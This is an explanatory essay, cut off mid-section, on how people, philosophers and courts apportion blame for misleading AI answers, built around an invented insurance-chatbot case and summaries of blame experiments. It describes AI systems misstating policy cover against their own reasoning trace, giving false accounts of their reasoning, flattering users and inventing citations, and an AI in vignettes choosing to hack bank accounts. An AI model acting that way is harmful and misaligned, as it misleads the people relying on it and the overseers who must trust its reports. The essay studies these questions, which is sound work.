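# Blame for misleading AI outputs: how users, philosophers and courts divide it among model, developer and deployer

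## What counts as a misleading output, and who can be blamed for it

When an AI system's answer leads someone to believe something false, the question of blame is who is at fault. Such answers now come mostly from large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write replies to questions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of American adults had used chatbots of this kind by June 2026. Psychologists study how people assign the blame, philosophers argue about who deserves it, and courts decide who must pay. Their answers may differ, partly because they often mean different things by "responsible".

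### The insurer and its assistant

In an invented case, a travel insurer puts an assistant on its website. The insurer pays an AI company for access to the underlying language model, and supplies the model with its policy documents and a page of instructions. A customer's employer withdraws her leave two weeks before a holiday, and she asks the assistant whether her policy pays if she cancels for that reason. Before the answer appears, the model writes out some working, known as a reasoning trace, which includes the clause that excludes cancellations for work. But the answer on her screen is that her policy covers the trip. She cancels, turns down the tour operator's offer to move her dates for free, and loses $2,000 when the insurer rejects her claim.

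The model is the program that produced the answer. The developer is the company that builds and trains it. The deployer, here the insurer, is the company that offers the model in a product to the public or to its customers. The user is the person who asks the question and relies on the answer. One company can be both developer and deployer. When two companies are involved, as when Microsoft ran its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4, Nguyen and colleagues expect them to divide the risk largely by contract. Here the customer is both the user and the victim, but in some experiments these are different people.

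Each party controls a different part of the process. The developer chooses the training data, the behaviour that training rewards, and the tests a model must pass before release. The insurer writes the instructions, selects the documents, designs the page, and decides whether to warn customers and whether to show them how the answer was reached. The customer decides how to phrase her question and whether to act on the reply without reading the policy or phoning someone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same layers from the developer's side. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from "developers" and from users, and a "chain of command" determines which prevail when they conflict. (By "developers" OpenAI means businesses that build products on its models, so the insurer would be one.) A deployer therefore has real but limited control, because someone else has set the model's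 basic behaviour and rules.

### Four kinds of misleading output

An output is misleading if it leads a reasonable reader to a false belief, even if the words are literally true and nobody intended to mislead. The reader must be reasonable because a customer who skims a clear refusal and takes it for a yes has made her own mistake. Intent is not required because it is hard to establish, and because a customer who loses $2,000 by relying on a misleading output loses the same amount whether or not anyone meant to mislead her.

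Some researchers define even "deception" without intent. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word for outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, so they don't have to settle what, if anything, a machine believes. A single misleading answer might not qualify, because the definition requires a systematic effect. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues describe "banal" deception, which requires no motive in the machine, only a setting in which people readily believe what they read.

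Other definitions require intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. Nobody could yet show that the insurer's assistant meets that standard. The clause in its working suggests deceit, but under the grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) a contradiction alone is insufficient evidence. Graders must compare the answer with the model's settled reasoning, not with every passing thought, and must set aside honest confusion and misreadings. Shi and colleagues make a similar point with a false claim about a food supplement, which could arise in three different ways. In the insurer's case, the same answer could appear because the model lost the clause between its working and its answer, because training rewarded agreeable replies,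 or because the model had an objective that a contented customer served.

The simplest kind of misleading output is a false statement, such as the assistant's claim that the policy covers the trip. Researchers have tested for this far more than for any other kind. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to score models, and found that all of them tested for fabricated content.

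A true statement can also leave a false impression. Suppose the reply had been that the policy includes cancellation cover of up to $5,000. That is correct, but a customer who has just explained why she wants to cancel will take it to mean that she is covered. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion and distinguish it from omission, which is failing to mention something relevant, though this reply involves both. Only three of the 50 benchmarks touched on pragmatic distortion and 18% tested for omission, so published error rates are a poor guide to how often either happens. Users do seem to encounter something similar. In Zhan and colleagues' survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, 54% said they had encountered oversimplified information and 42% outdated information, the two most common complaints. Respondents chose from the researchers' list and answered from memory, so the figures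 reflect what people notice.

An assistant can also claim authority or sources that it lacks. It might add falsely that the claims team has confirmed the cover, or cite a clause that the policy does not contain. The user's false belief is then about what supports the answer, which may itself be right. Earlier studies collected in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) put the rate of invented citations anywhere from 6% to over 90%, too wide a range to support a general figure. People may be better at detecting false authority than other kinds of manipulation. In the paper's own study, 34 participants saw pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. They readily flagged simulated authority but often accepted flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behavior.

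Finally, a model can give an account of its reasoning that does not match what produced the answer. If the customer asks how the assistant reached its conclusion, and it replies that it checked the exclusions and found none that applied, she has a second misleading output. Trace-answer divergence, the conflict between the working and the answer in the insurer case, is a related but separate problem. Software offers a close parallel, and there a reader can check the description against the code. One model in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) wrote a program for child-welfare agencies and described it as ranking cases by the risk of a new referral if the agency did not take up the case. But the program learned both from cases that agencies had taken up and from cases they had not, so it predicted something else. When the prompt supplied context, such misleading claims appeared in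 8.1% of responses from an initial set of models and 0.15% from a set of frontier models. With no guidance on method, the rates were 3.8% and 1.1%. The fault is rare among the frontier models on that task, but it is easier to describe code correctly than to describe one's own inner workings.

### Cause, blame, explanation, liability and trust

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort the meanings of "responsible" with a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. They suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many things pass this test, including the model's answer, the insurer's decision to put the assistant online, and the customer's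 decision to cancel.

Blame asks for more. To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and are at fault for it, and a person can cause a loss without any wrong at all. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can be a cause but cannot have moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. On their view the model in the insurer case contributed to the loss and is not to blame for it. (Many people blame models regardless.)

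*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did, from blameworthiness. Someone called to answer can offer a good justification, which shows that the conduct was not wrong, or a good excuse, which concedes the wrong but shows that blame is out of place. Blame remains possible only if both fail. The customer can therefore demand an explanation from the insurer before anyone knows whether the insurer did anything wrong.

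Liability is a legal duty to compensate or otherwise answer for a harm. A company can be liable even if nobody blames it, as when an employer must pay for an employee's mistake. Trust in an assistant is the expectation that its future answers will be reliable, and people can lose it even when everyone agrees that nobody was at fault.

The party that causes a loss can be different from the one that is to blame, owes an explanation, has to pay compensation or loses the customer's trust. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant leaves an exclusion out of its answer, and a customer loses money as a result. The developer knew that a recent update had made the model drop exclusions but kept this from its business clients. The insurer had tested the assistant carefully before the update. In this case, the model's answer caused the loss, and the developer is to blame. The insurer owes the customer an explanation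 because she dealt with nobody else, and it has a decent excuse. A court might still make the insurer pay. The customer could also lose trust in a rival insurer and refuse to use its chatbot, even if that chatbot is sound. Any of these elements can also be missing while the others remain, which is why the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish several "responsibility gaps", including gaps in culpability and public accountability.

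It is less clear whether ordinary people keep these notions apart. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) had participants judge one-sentence statements about an agent that had advised on or decided a defendant's bail. The statements were that the agent's decision led to the outcome, that it should justify its advice, that it deserved blame, and that it should compensate those harmed. Judgements of cause, blame and liability clustered together, but judgements that rise and fall together can still differ in level. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who ordered an AI system to hack bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame, and gave the user 82 and 87. Asking participants only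 about "responsibility" would obscure that difference.

### Three ways to measure blame

Researchers collect these judgements in three main formats. Carro and Lagnado asked participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among victim, deployer, user and AI system, with the shares totalling 100. They use "blame" to mean these findings of fault, a more legal sense than the everyday one. In YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors*, over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets picked the one party most to blame when a chatbot gives inaccurate information.

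To illustrate the effect of the format with invented numbers, suppose 100 people have read about the insurer. Sixty would rate the insurer's blame at 80 and the developer's at 70, and the other forty would do the reverse. All of them would give the model 30 and the customer 20. The example assumes that they scale these ratings down in proportion when they have to divide 100 points.

| What the survey asks for | Insurer | Developer | Model | Customer |
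|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings from 0 to 100 (average) | 76 | 74 | 30 | 20 |
| Shares that must total 100 (average) | 38 | 37 | 15 | 10 |
| The one party most to blame (% of people) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The opinions are the same in every row, but a newspaper could report from the bottom row that the public blames the insurer by a wide margin and that nobody blames the customer. In the top row, the insurer and developer are only two points apart, and everyone blames the customer a little. Fixed shares don't show how much blame there is in total. If all 100 people thought the incident half as serious and halved every rating, the middle row would not change. The shares also depend on who is on the list. If the model were removed, the customer's share would rise from 10 to about 12, although nobody would think any worse of her.

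Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total. An insurer that never tested its assistant is no less careless because the developer was careless too. Compensation payments must add up to the customer's loss, so a study of jurors has good reason to use shares. But people do not reliably divide blame into shares when left to themselves. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* (Nordbye and Teigen, 2014) reports from earlier research that separate ratings of two people tend to add up to about 100%, but that ratings of more than two people do not, unless participants have a fixed number of points to hand out. Ratings of two parties can also add up to more than 100. In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, where the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack banks to get it, the average blame ratings were 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user, a total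 of 123.4.

In YouGov's survey, the share of consumers who held the company responsible depended on the question. Asked who was most to blame, 54% named the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and 3% the customer. Asked whether companies should generally be held responsible for incorrect information from their chatbots, 71% agreed. These answers are consistent, because someone can blame the developer most and still think that the company should answer for what its chatbot tells people. Neither percentage measures how much of the blame the company bears.

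Many of the experiments also concern something other than misleading answers. Carro and Lagnado used bank hacking, Lima and colleagues used bail decisions, and Nguyen and colleagues used a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. A more recent YouGov poll, in which 56% of Britons put most responsibility on "the company that built and deployed the AI system", concerned AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers, and its wording merges developer and deployer. When an AI system empties a bank account, the victim need not have believed anything. A misleading answer does harm only when someone believes it and acts on it, which gives the user a role that may be absent from these other harms, and perhaps a larger share of the blame. The kind of harm clearly makes some difference. Among the mock jurors of Nguyen and colleagues, the proportion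 of judgements that gave the AI system any fault ranged from 9.5% for the weight-loss plan to 39.6% for the leaked manuscript, with the same procedure throughout. Results from hacked accounts or lost files are therefore only indirect evidence about the insurer's customer. The chatbot survey has a crude format but concerns a situation much closer to hers.

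## How a person moves from noticing a misleading answer to blaming someone

People blame someone for a misleading answer only after they notice that something has gone wrong, and a fluent answer shows few signs of being false. The insurer's customer learns that the answer she got was false only when the insurer rejects her claim. By then she has lost her money, so she starts from the loss and looks for whoever might have caused it.

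### What people notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi and colleagues tested what people notice in the reply itself. The participants, all regular chatbot users under 30, discussed eleven short conversations, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without revealing that one was meant to be. If a participant noticed nothing, the interviewer explained the type of manipulation before moving on.

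Participants were good at spotting obviously inappropriate replies. Thirty-one noticed when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, 31 noticed product recommendations slipped into advice about sleep, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed mental health counsellor. But only 19 noticed padding in an answer about computer code, and only 17 noticed flattery.

It is unclear how often participants recognised the manipulation. Shi and colleagues report that they did so in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the eleven manipulations (68%). The higher figure may include people who saw the problem only after the interviewer explained it. The count for flattery also differs, from 17 in one part of the results to 25 in a later part.

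People who missed a manipulation often mistook it for ordinary good service. Some read padding as thoroughness, and some got the information they wanted and ignored the rest. Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. One woman, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would have believed a chatbot that placed her IQ in the top 1–2% of the population. Another was touched by a reply that praised a user for stopping medication, until she compared it with the more careful version beside it, which the insurer's customer cannot do.

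Misleading answers are especially hard to catch when they are partly right. In early 2024, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 12 of the ChatGPT users from their survey. One, a marketing manager, had asked for the leading figures in her industry and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones. Two others said they struggled to check answers outside their own field. Nine of the 12 decided whether to check an answer based on how much depended on it. By that standard the customer should have checked, but she had asked because, like most people, she didn't know how to read an insurance policy.

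When these users did catch an error, they usually tried to correct the chatbot. Three just told it that it was wrong, but most gave it more information, such as an error message or examples of their own writing. Four saw an improvement, all after giving explicit instructions, and five saw none. One man never tried because he lost interest once an answer was wrong. None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences. An error that someone catches in time is a nuisance to fix or ignore, and it need not lead to blame.

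### Whom people name first

In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, participants held different parties responsible for different kinds of manipulation. For the fake counsellor, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user, while 2 said that nobody was responsible. When the chatbot made up a list of academic sources, a scenario the researchers labelled "Opaque Reasoning Processes", 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. For flattery, 6 named the user.

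Shi and colleagues link these answers to whether participants noticed the manipulation. Participants who noticed it and thought it deceptive often blamed the company's design choices, while those who missed it or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. This is a plausible reading of the interviews, but the paper has no counts linking what participants noticed to whom they blamed. Differences between the scenarios could also explain the pattern. A false licence number looks like something a person decided to put there, whereas invented references look like a malfunction, so participants could blame the company for the first and the model for the second even if they noticed both equally well.

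Everyone Zhan and colleagues surveyed had reported receiving deceptive answers from ChatGPT. Half held its designers or creators responsible, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named users. People who said they were deceived very often tended to name the designers, while people who said it was rare tended to name the company. In the interviews, nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT has no consciousness, does not deceive on purpose and so should not be held responsible. One of them attributed its errors to incompetence. Some people named several parties: eight thought its engineers were responsible, five the company that runs it and four the users. One man named ChatGPT because it was the only thing he had dealt with.

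### The path model of blame

Both studies asked who was responsible. The psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, leave that word out of their account as "hopelessly equivocal", because researchers have used it for cause, obligation, intention and blame alike. Their path model replaces it with a series of narrower questions:

1. Did something happen that violated a norm?
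2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it?
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify what happened?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so?

If no agent caused the event, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame. If an agent did cause it, blame depends on whether the agent acted intentionally. People treat an act as intentional when the agent wanted the result, believed the act would produce it, intended to act, had the necessary skill, and was aware of what they were doing. People then consider the agent's reasons, and blame the agent less for acting in self-defence and more for acting out of selfishness or revenge.

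When harm is unintentional, people ask whether the agent had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The obligation can come from the agent's role, their relationship to the victim or the situation. Capacity means being able both to foresee the harm and to do something about it. An agent deserves blame only if they had both the obligation and the capacity. People usually consider obligation first because it takes less information. For example, they can judge that someone had an obligation by knowing that the person was driving the car, without knowing what the person could see. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) called an earlier version of this account a "step model" because each judgement builds on the one before.

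The steps can be quick. People who hear that a man forgot his wife's birthday know at once that he did not mean to and that he should have remembered. They look for more information only about what the story leaves unclear.

Malle and colleagues report several tests of this order from their own laboratory. Participants read about a bad event and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They asked first who caused it, then whether the person acted intentionally and, if so, for what reasons. When the researchers instead offered different kinds of information, participants were quickest to accept the kind that the path model predicts, even with only two seconds to decide. In a further experiment, participants read sentences such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident. They took longer to revise their judgement when they then learned Eric's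 reasons, which imply that he meant to do it, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it.

The results are less clear for unintentional harm. Participants asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but they also asked for background and about other people who might be involved. There is also little direct evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories in which it is obvious. Both gaps matter for AI, where harm is often unintended and several companies may be involved. These tests concerned human wrongdoers, though Nguyen and colleagues later tested the path model with mock jurors in AI cases.

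### Applying the path model to the insurer

The insurer's website wrongly stated that the customer was covered, which in her view violated a norm. Four parties had some part in this.

The assistant produced the answer, but Malle and colleagues hold that an agent is open to blame only if the norm applies to it and it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Someone who thinks a language model cannot do this will stop there, much as nine of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees did. People may be readier to think it can when a system seems autonomous, and those who do will go on to consider whether it misled the customer intentionally. The answer alone looks like a mistake, but the assistant's written working lets the customer see that it had found the exclusion and told her the opposite, which looks deliberate. Even so, the working suggests awareness at most and contains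 no sign of a desire to mislead her.

The insurer chose to put the assistant online but did not intend the false answer, so blame depends on whether it should and could have prevented the error. It clearly had an obligation to, because it sells the policy and wrote the exclusion, but its capacity to do so is open to dispute. It could have tested the assistant on common reasons for cancelling, or displayed the relevant clause beside every answer about cover. If it did both and the error still got through, people should blame it less. If it had instead instructed the assistant to sound positive about cover so that fewer customers would phone, the customer might conclude that it meant to mislead her. She would then judge its reasons, and saving money on phone calls would be a weak justification.

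The developer may have been best able to prevent the error, especially if it rewarded agreeable replies in training and knew how that affected accuracy. But the customer has never dealt with the developer and may not know which company it is. She cannot judge what it foresaw or could have changed, so she may never blame it, even if it was at fault.

The customer herself cancelled the trip, but she didn't mean to lose money. People may think she should have read her policy, which she was able to do. But the company that wrote it had just given her a clear answer, which made the loss harder to foresee. She may judge herself more harshly than others do. Malle and colleagues note that victims of assaults and serious accidents often blame themselves because they believe they could have prevented what happened.

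If the customer complains, she will need evidence. People accept "it's just wrong" as a complete judgement of an act, but they expect reasons when someone is blamed. *A Theory of Blame* explains this by the damage public blame can do. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the path model, adds that blaming can harm the critic and the community as well as the accused, so communities set standards of evidence for it. The customer can show the answer and her loss, but the two companies hold the evidence on intention and prevention, such as test results, instructions and training details.

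### When the wish to blame comes first

In the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people quickly form a good or bad impression of the person, the act or the outcome, and a bad impression makes them want to blame. They then interpret the evidence about control and cause in a way that supports the blame. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) call this "blame validation" in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*.

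In one of Alicke's early experiments, participants read about John, who hit another car at a junction while driving home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine from his parents. The story also included one other possible cause: a branch hiding the stop sign, oil on the road, or a second driver who had ignored a stop sign. Whichever other cause the story included, more participants named John as the primary cause when he was hiding cocaine than when he was hiding the present, although what he was hiding played no part in the crash.

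A customer who already believes that insurers look for excuses not to pay might reason in the same way. She would blame the insurer first, then readily conclude that it knew its assistant was unreliable and could have fixed it. To her, it would feel as if she blamed the insurer because of that conclusion.

Malle and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows any distortion. Someone hiding drugs might well drive faster and pay less attention, which would be a good reason to blame him more, and the researchers did not ask participants whether they assumed this. Malle and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a story in which a homeowner shoots a man he takes for an intruder. Participants blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend. A desire to blame should have raised blame above the level set by participants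 who learned nothing about the man. But participants who read about the boyfriend did not blame the homeowner significantly more than that group did, and those who read about the burglar blamed the homeowner less.

The size of the loss raises the same issue. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes research by Kneer and Machery that found severe harm leads to harsher judgements in two ways. People infer that whoever caused the harm was more careless, which fits the path model. They also impose stiffer penalties even when perceived carelessness is held constant, which fits Alicke's account better. The overall effect appears small. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that found an average correlation of 0.17 between severity and blame, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People would probably blame the insurer somewhat more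 for a $2,000 loss than for a $50 one, but the amount should matter less than what they think the insurer knew.

### Choosing one cause from a chain

The customer's loss had many causes, from the model's training to her refusal of new dates, but people who ask what caused a loss usually want to hear only one or two of them.

One thing that guides people's choice of a cause is abnormality, an idea Alicke and colleagues trace to Hart and another legal philosopher, Tony Honoré. People who ask why an operating room caught fire want to hear about the lighted cigarette, not that oxygen supports combustion. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk that administrators are allowed to take but professors are not. An administrator and a professor each take one, and she has none left when an important message arrives. Participants rated the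 professor as much more of a cause, although both had taken a pen.

What counts as abnormal depends on what people expect. According to Gerstenberg (2018), most accounts predict that people hold someone more responsible for an unexpected action than for an expected one. Someone who expects chatbots to be right will see the false answer as what went wrong, while someone who expects them to make mistakes may instead find it strange that the customer cancelled a holiday on a chatbot's word. Public blame for misleading answers could therefore shift as people's experience of AI changes, even if the answers stay the same.

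People also tend to put more weight on causes closer to the outcome. Suppose two players each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. The first gets heads and the second tails. Either could have changed the result, but most people expect the first player to blame the second more than the other way round. The chance of winning was still one half after the first toss, and the second toss reduced it to zero. Alicke and colleagues also describe a story in which one assassin poisons a crime boss and another runs his car off the road before the poison works. Most people name the second assassin as the cause, although the victim would have died anyway. In the insurer's case, people would tend to put more weight on the answer and the customer's own decisions than on anything the developer did during training.

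Foreseeability can increase blame. Lagnado and Channon described a woman who assembles a chair that collapses under her sister. Participants blamed the woman more if she had expected the chair to fail, and also if failure was objectively more likely. An insurer can easily foresee that customers will act on what they read about cover on its website, even though it decided to deploy the assistant months before the loss.

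Deciding what caused a loss is also different from deciding whom to blame. In one study, people with spinal-cord injuries gave their own actions the same causal importance as outside raters did, but blamed themselves much more. When people think "if only", they tend to pick something they could have controlled. The customer may believe the assistant caused her loss and still blame herself for not phoning.

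### Where the predictions differ

These accounts agree on much of the insurer's case but differ when new facts emerge, as three examples show. The table applies each account to the insurer.

| New fact | Path model | Culpable control | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer once underpaid its staff | More blame only if this suggests carelessness with the assistant | More blame, and a stronger belief that it could have prevented the error | No change in its causal role |
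| It tested the assistant thoroughly | Less blame | Little change among people who already want to blame it | It seems less of a cause |
| Rival insurers all use untested assistants | Less blame only if this changes what people think it owed its customers | Little change if people still think it behaved badly | It seems less of a cause |

Evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant bad character increases blame. Alicke and Zell found that people blamed a dislikable man more than a likeable one for accidentally hitting a cyclist with his car, although his unpleasantness had nothing to do with the accident. Malle and colleagues question whether Alicke and Zell kept character separate from the event. In a companion story, a man gets into a fight because he wrongly thinks a woman is being attacked, and he punches her by accident. Participants might reasonably doubt that a dislikable man had made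 an honest mistake. In a study by Nadler, character affected blame when each participant read about one person, but not when participants compared a good and a bad person who had caused the same harm. This result fits Nadler's view that the comparison made people notice and correct a bias, but it also fits Malle and colleagues' view that the comparison helped people see that character was not the relevant cause.

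The path model better predicts how people respond to new evidence. In four studies from Malle's laboratory, participants first judged blame, then learned something that made the act look better or worse. They lowered their blame as readily as they raised it, and ended at about the same level as people who had received all the information at once. If they had mainly been looking for support for their first reaction, information that made the act look better should have had less effect than information that made it look worse. Participants had nothing at stake, however, and a customer who has lost $2,000 may be harder to persuade.

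Alicke and colleagues tested the influence of common practice with a story about students who obtain a copy of their final exam in advance. The versions varied whether all or none of the other students cheated, and whether one student, John Granger, did the same. In each version, his grade deprives another student of her chance to go to medical school. Participants gave Granger by far the lowest causal ratings when he alone refused to cheat, as the culpable control model predicts. This counts against the view that people see someone as more of a cause when he does what others do not. It is less of a problem for the view that people look for broken rules, since cheating breaks a rule however many students do it. On either view, an insurer that skipped its tests would probably get little sympathy for pointing out that its rivals had skipped theirs.

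## When people blame the model itself

Some people readily blame machines, while others refuse to blame them for anything. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite experiments by Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60–70% of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for violating a moral norm. In a mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants blamed the AI system.

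In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated how much they blamed an AI system, its developer and its user, and explained their rating of the AI. The best predictor of that rating was whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Participants who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as its developer and its user. An average rating for an AI system can therefore hide a split between people who think a machine can be blamed and people who would not blame one whatever it did.

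Philosophers disagree about whether a model can deserve blame, but even people willing to blame one don't always do so. They may be more likely to blame it if it seems to have acted on its own or on purpose, if its act was the last one before the harm, or if it seems to have a mind. These features often occur together, so it takes an experiment to find out which of them matters.

### Five experiments about a hacked bank

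In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado published five experiments with British and American adults. Participants read about an AI system, a user called Henry Brown, and the hacking of hundreds of accounts at an invented bank. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how able it was to foresee what would happen. The harm was theft, not a misleading answer, so the results apply to the insurer's assistant only by analogy.

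Study 1 had 50 participants. Each of the other studies had about 160, divided among different versions of the story. The table gives the average blame ratings for every study except the third, which swapped the roles of Brown and the AI.

| Study | What happened | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 45.0 | 78.4 | not in the story |
| 2 | User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in the story |
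| 2 | User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in the story |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in the story |
| 4 | User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4 | AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5 | User orders the hacking | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (tool) | not in the story |
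| 5 | AI chooses to hack | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (tool) | not in the story |

In Study 1, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to rob a bank. Participants blamed the AI far more than Brown. They also rated it as more of a cause than Brown (80.4 against 42.2) and better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

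The ratings reversed in Study 2 when Brown ordered the hacking himself. The AI broke into the accounts in both versions, so its closeness to the harm cannot explain the reversal. The versions differed in who chose the crime. A third version gave the AI still more freedom. Brown only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded by itself that money would increase its influence. Participants blamed the AI no more than when Brown had asked for money, and they blamed Brown just as much, although he had asked for nothing.

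The wording of the stories probably contributed to the reversal. Brown is "a malicious user" in the version with the explicit order and just "a user" in the others. When the AI picks the method, the text says that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", so participants did not have to work out how independent the system was. The insurer's customer sees only an answer on a web page, and nobody tells her whether the assistant took any initiative.

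Study 3 swapped the roles of Brown and the AI. In one version the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank, and in the other it told him only to generate money and he chose the method. Comparing its ratings with Study 2's shows how much people blamed a human and an AI for the same conduct.

| Conduct | Blame when a human did it | Blame when the AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
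| Carrying out the order | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asking only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Choosing to hack | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human got more blame in every row. The AI got more blame than Brown in Study 1 because it had done something worse, and a man who did the same thing as the AI got 20 points more than it did. The gap between human and AI was widest for following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume a person who carries out a criminal order shares its aim, because he could have refused, but see an AI system as bound by its instructions. If they are right, the customer would blame the assistant less if she learned that the insurer had told it to reassure people about their cover, and more if it seemed to have come up with the pleasing answer by itself.

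### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

Study 4 introduced the company that had built the AI. Where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's own tests had already shown that the system could find ways to attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases, and in the second they blamed it more than anyone else. (The paper's discussion calls the AI "significantly more blameworthy" there, which is true only in comparison with the user.)

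Participants blamed a developer who ignored a known danger no more than one who failed to look for dangers. This is surprising, because they rated the developer who had seen the test results as better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). But Brown's actions also differed between the two versions, and his plan to rob a bank may have drawn attention away from the company's carelessness.

When the AI chose to hack, the user, Brown, seemed to get less blame if a developer was also involved. His blame was 49.7 in Study 2 and 36.4 in Study 4, which added the developer. The AI's blame fell by about five points, which could easily be chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party changes how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this is weak. The drop in Brown's blame was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and a direct comparison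 did not show that it was reliably larger than the AI's. Participants in Study 2 had also read about Brown's political campaign, which Studies 1 and 4 left out. His blame in Study 1 was 45, so the developer may account for a drop of less than nine points. On the other hand, Brown's blame fell even though Study 4 gave him an extra fault, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

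Study 5 makes the conclusion look even less likely. Its story had no developer and split the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool", software that carried out the plan. When the AI chose to hack, Brown's blame dropped to 28.2, lower than when the story included the developer, even though Brown was the only human in it. The simplest explanation is that people blame the user less when there are more parties to consider, whatever those parties are. Blame for the AI barely changed, averaging 74.6 across its two parts compared with 73.7 for the undivided system.

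The tool also got somewhat more blame than the language model that directed it, but only when the AI had chosen the crime. Closeness to the harm therefore seems to slightly affect how people divide blame between two pieces of software, even though Brown's distance from the harm did not protect him from blame when he gave the order.

### Does it matter if the model seems to have a mind?

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people credit AI systems with a moderate capacity to plan and act, but little capacity to sense and feel. People also think these systems have a moderate capacity to do right or wrong.

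People who see more of a mind in an AI tend to blame it more. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven real cases, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost only light-skinned winners. Participants who read about a bad outcome thought that the AI had acted more wrongly, but did not think worse of the organisation, the programmer or the users. The more mind they saw in the AI, the more intention and wrongness they attributed to it. However, only 43.5% of those who read about a bad outcome were sure that a moral violation had occurred. The link with perceived mind is only a correlation, and someone already angry with a system might decide afterwards that it must have known what it was doing, much as Alicke's culpable control model would predict.

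Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested the direction of the effect by changing how human the AI seemed. In one experiment, 163 participants read about an AI that had put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines or had censored important news. Some were told only that it was an AI, while others read a humanlike description of it, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who owned a dog and liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. The description raised the average rating of the AI's mind only from 2.3 to 3.0 on a 7-point scale, but participants blamed the humanlike AI more, by about 0.7 points, also on a 7-point scale. They did not like or trust it any less.

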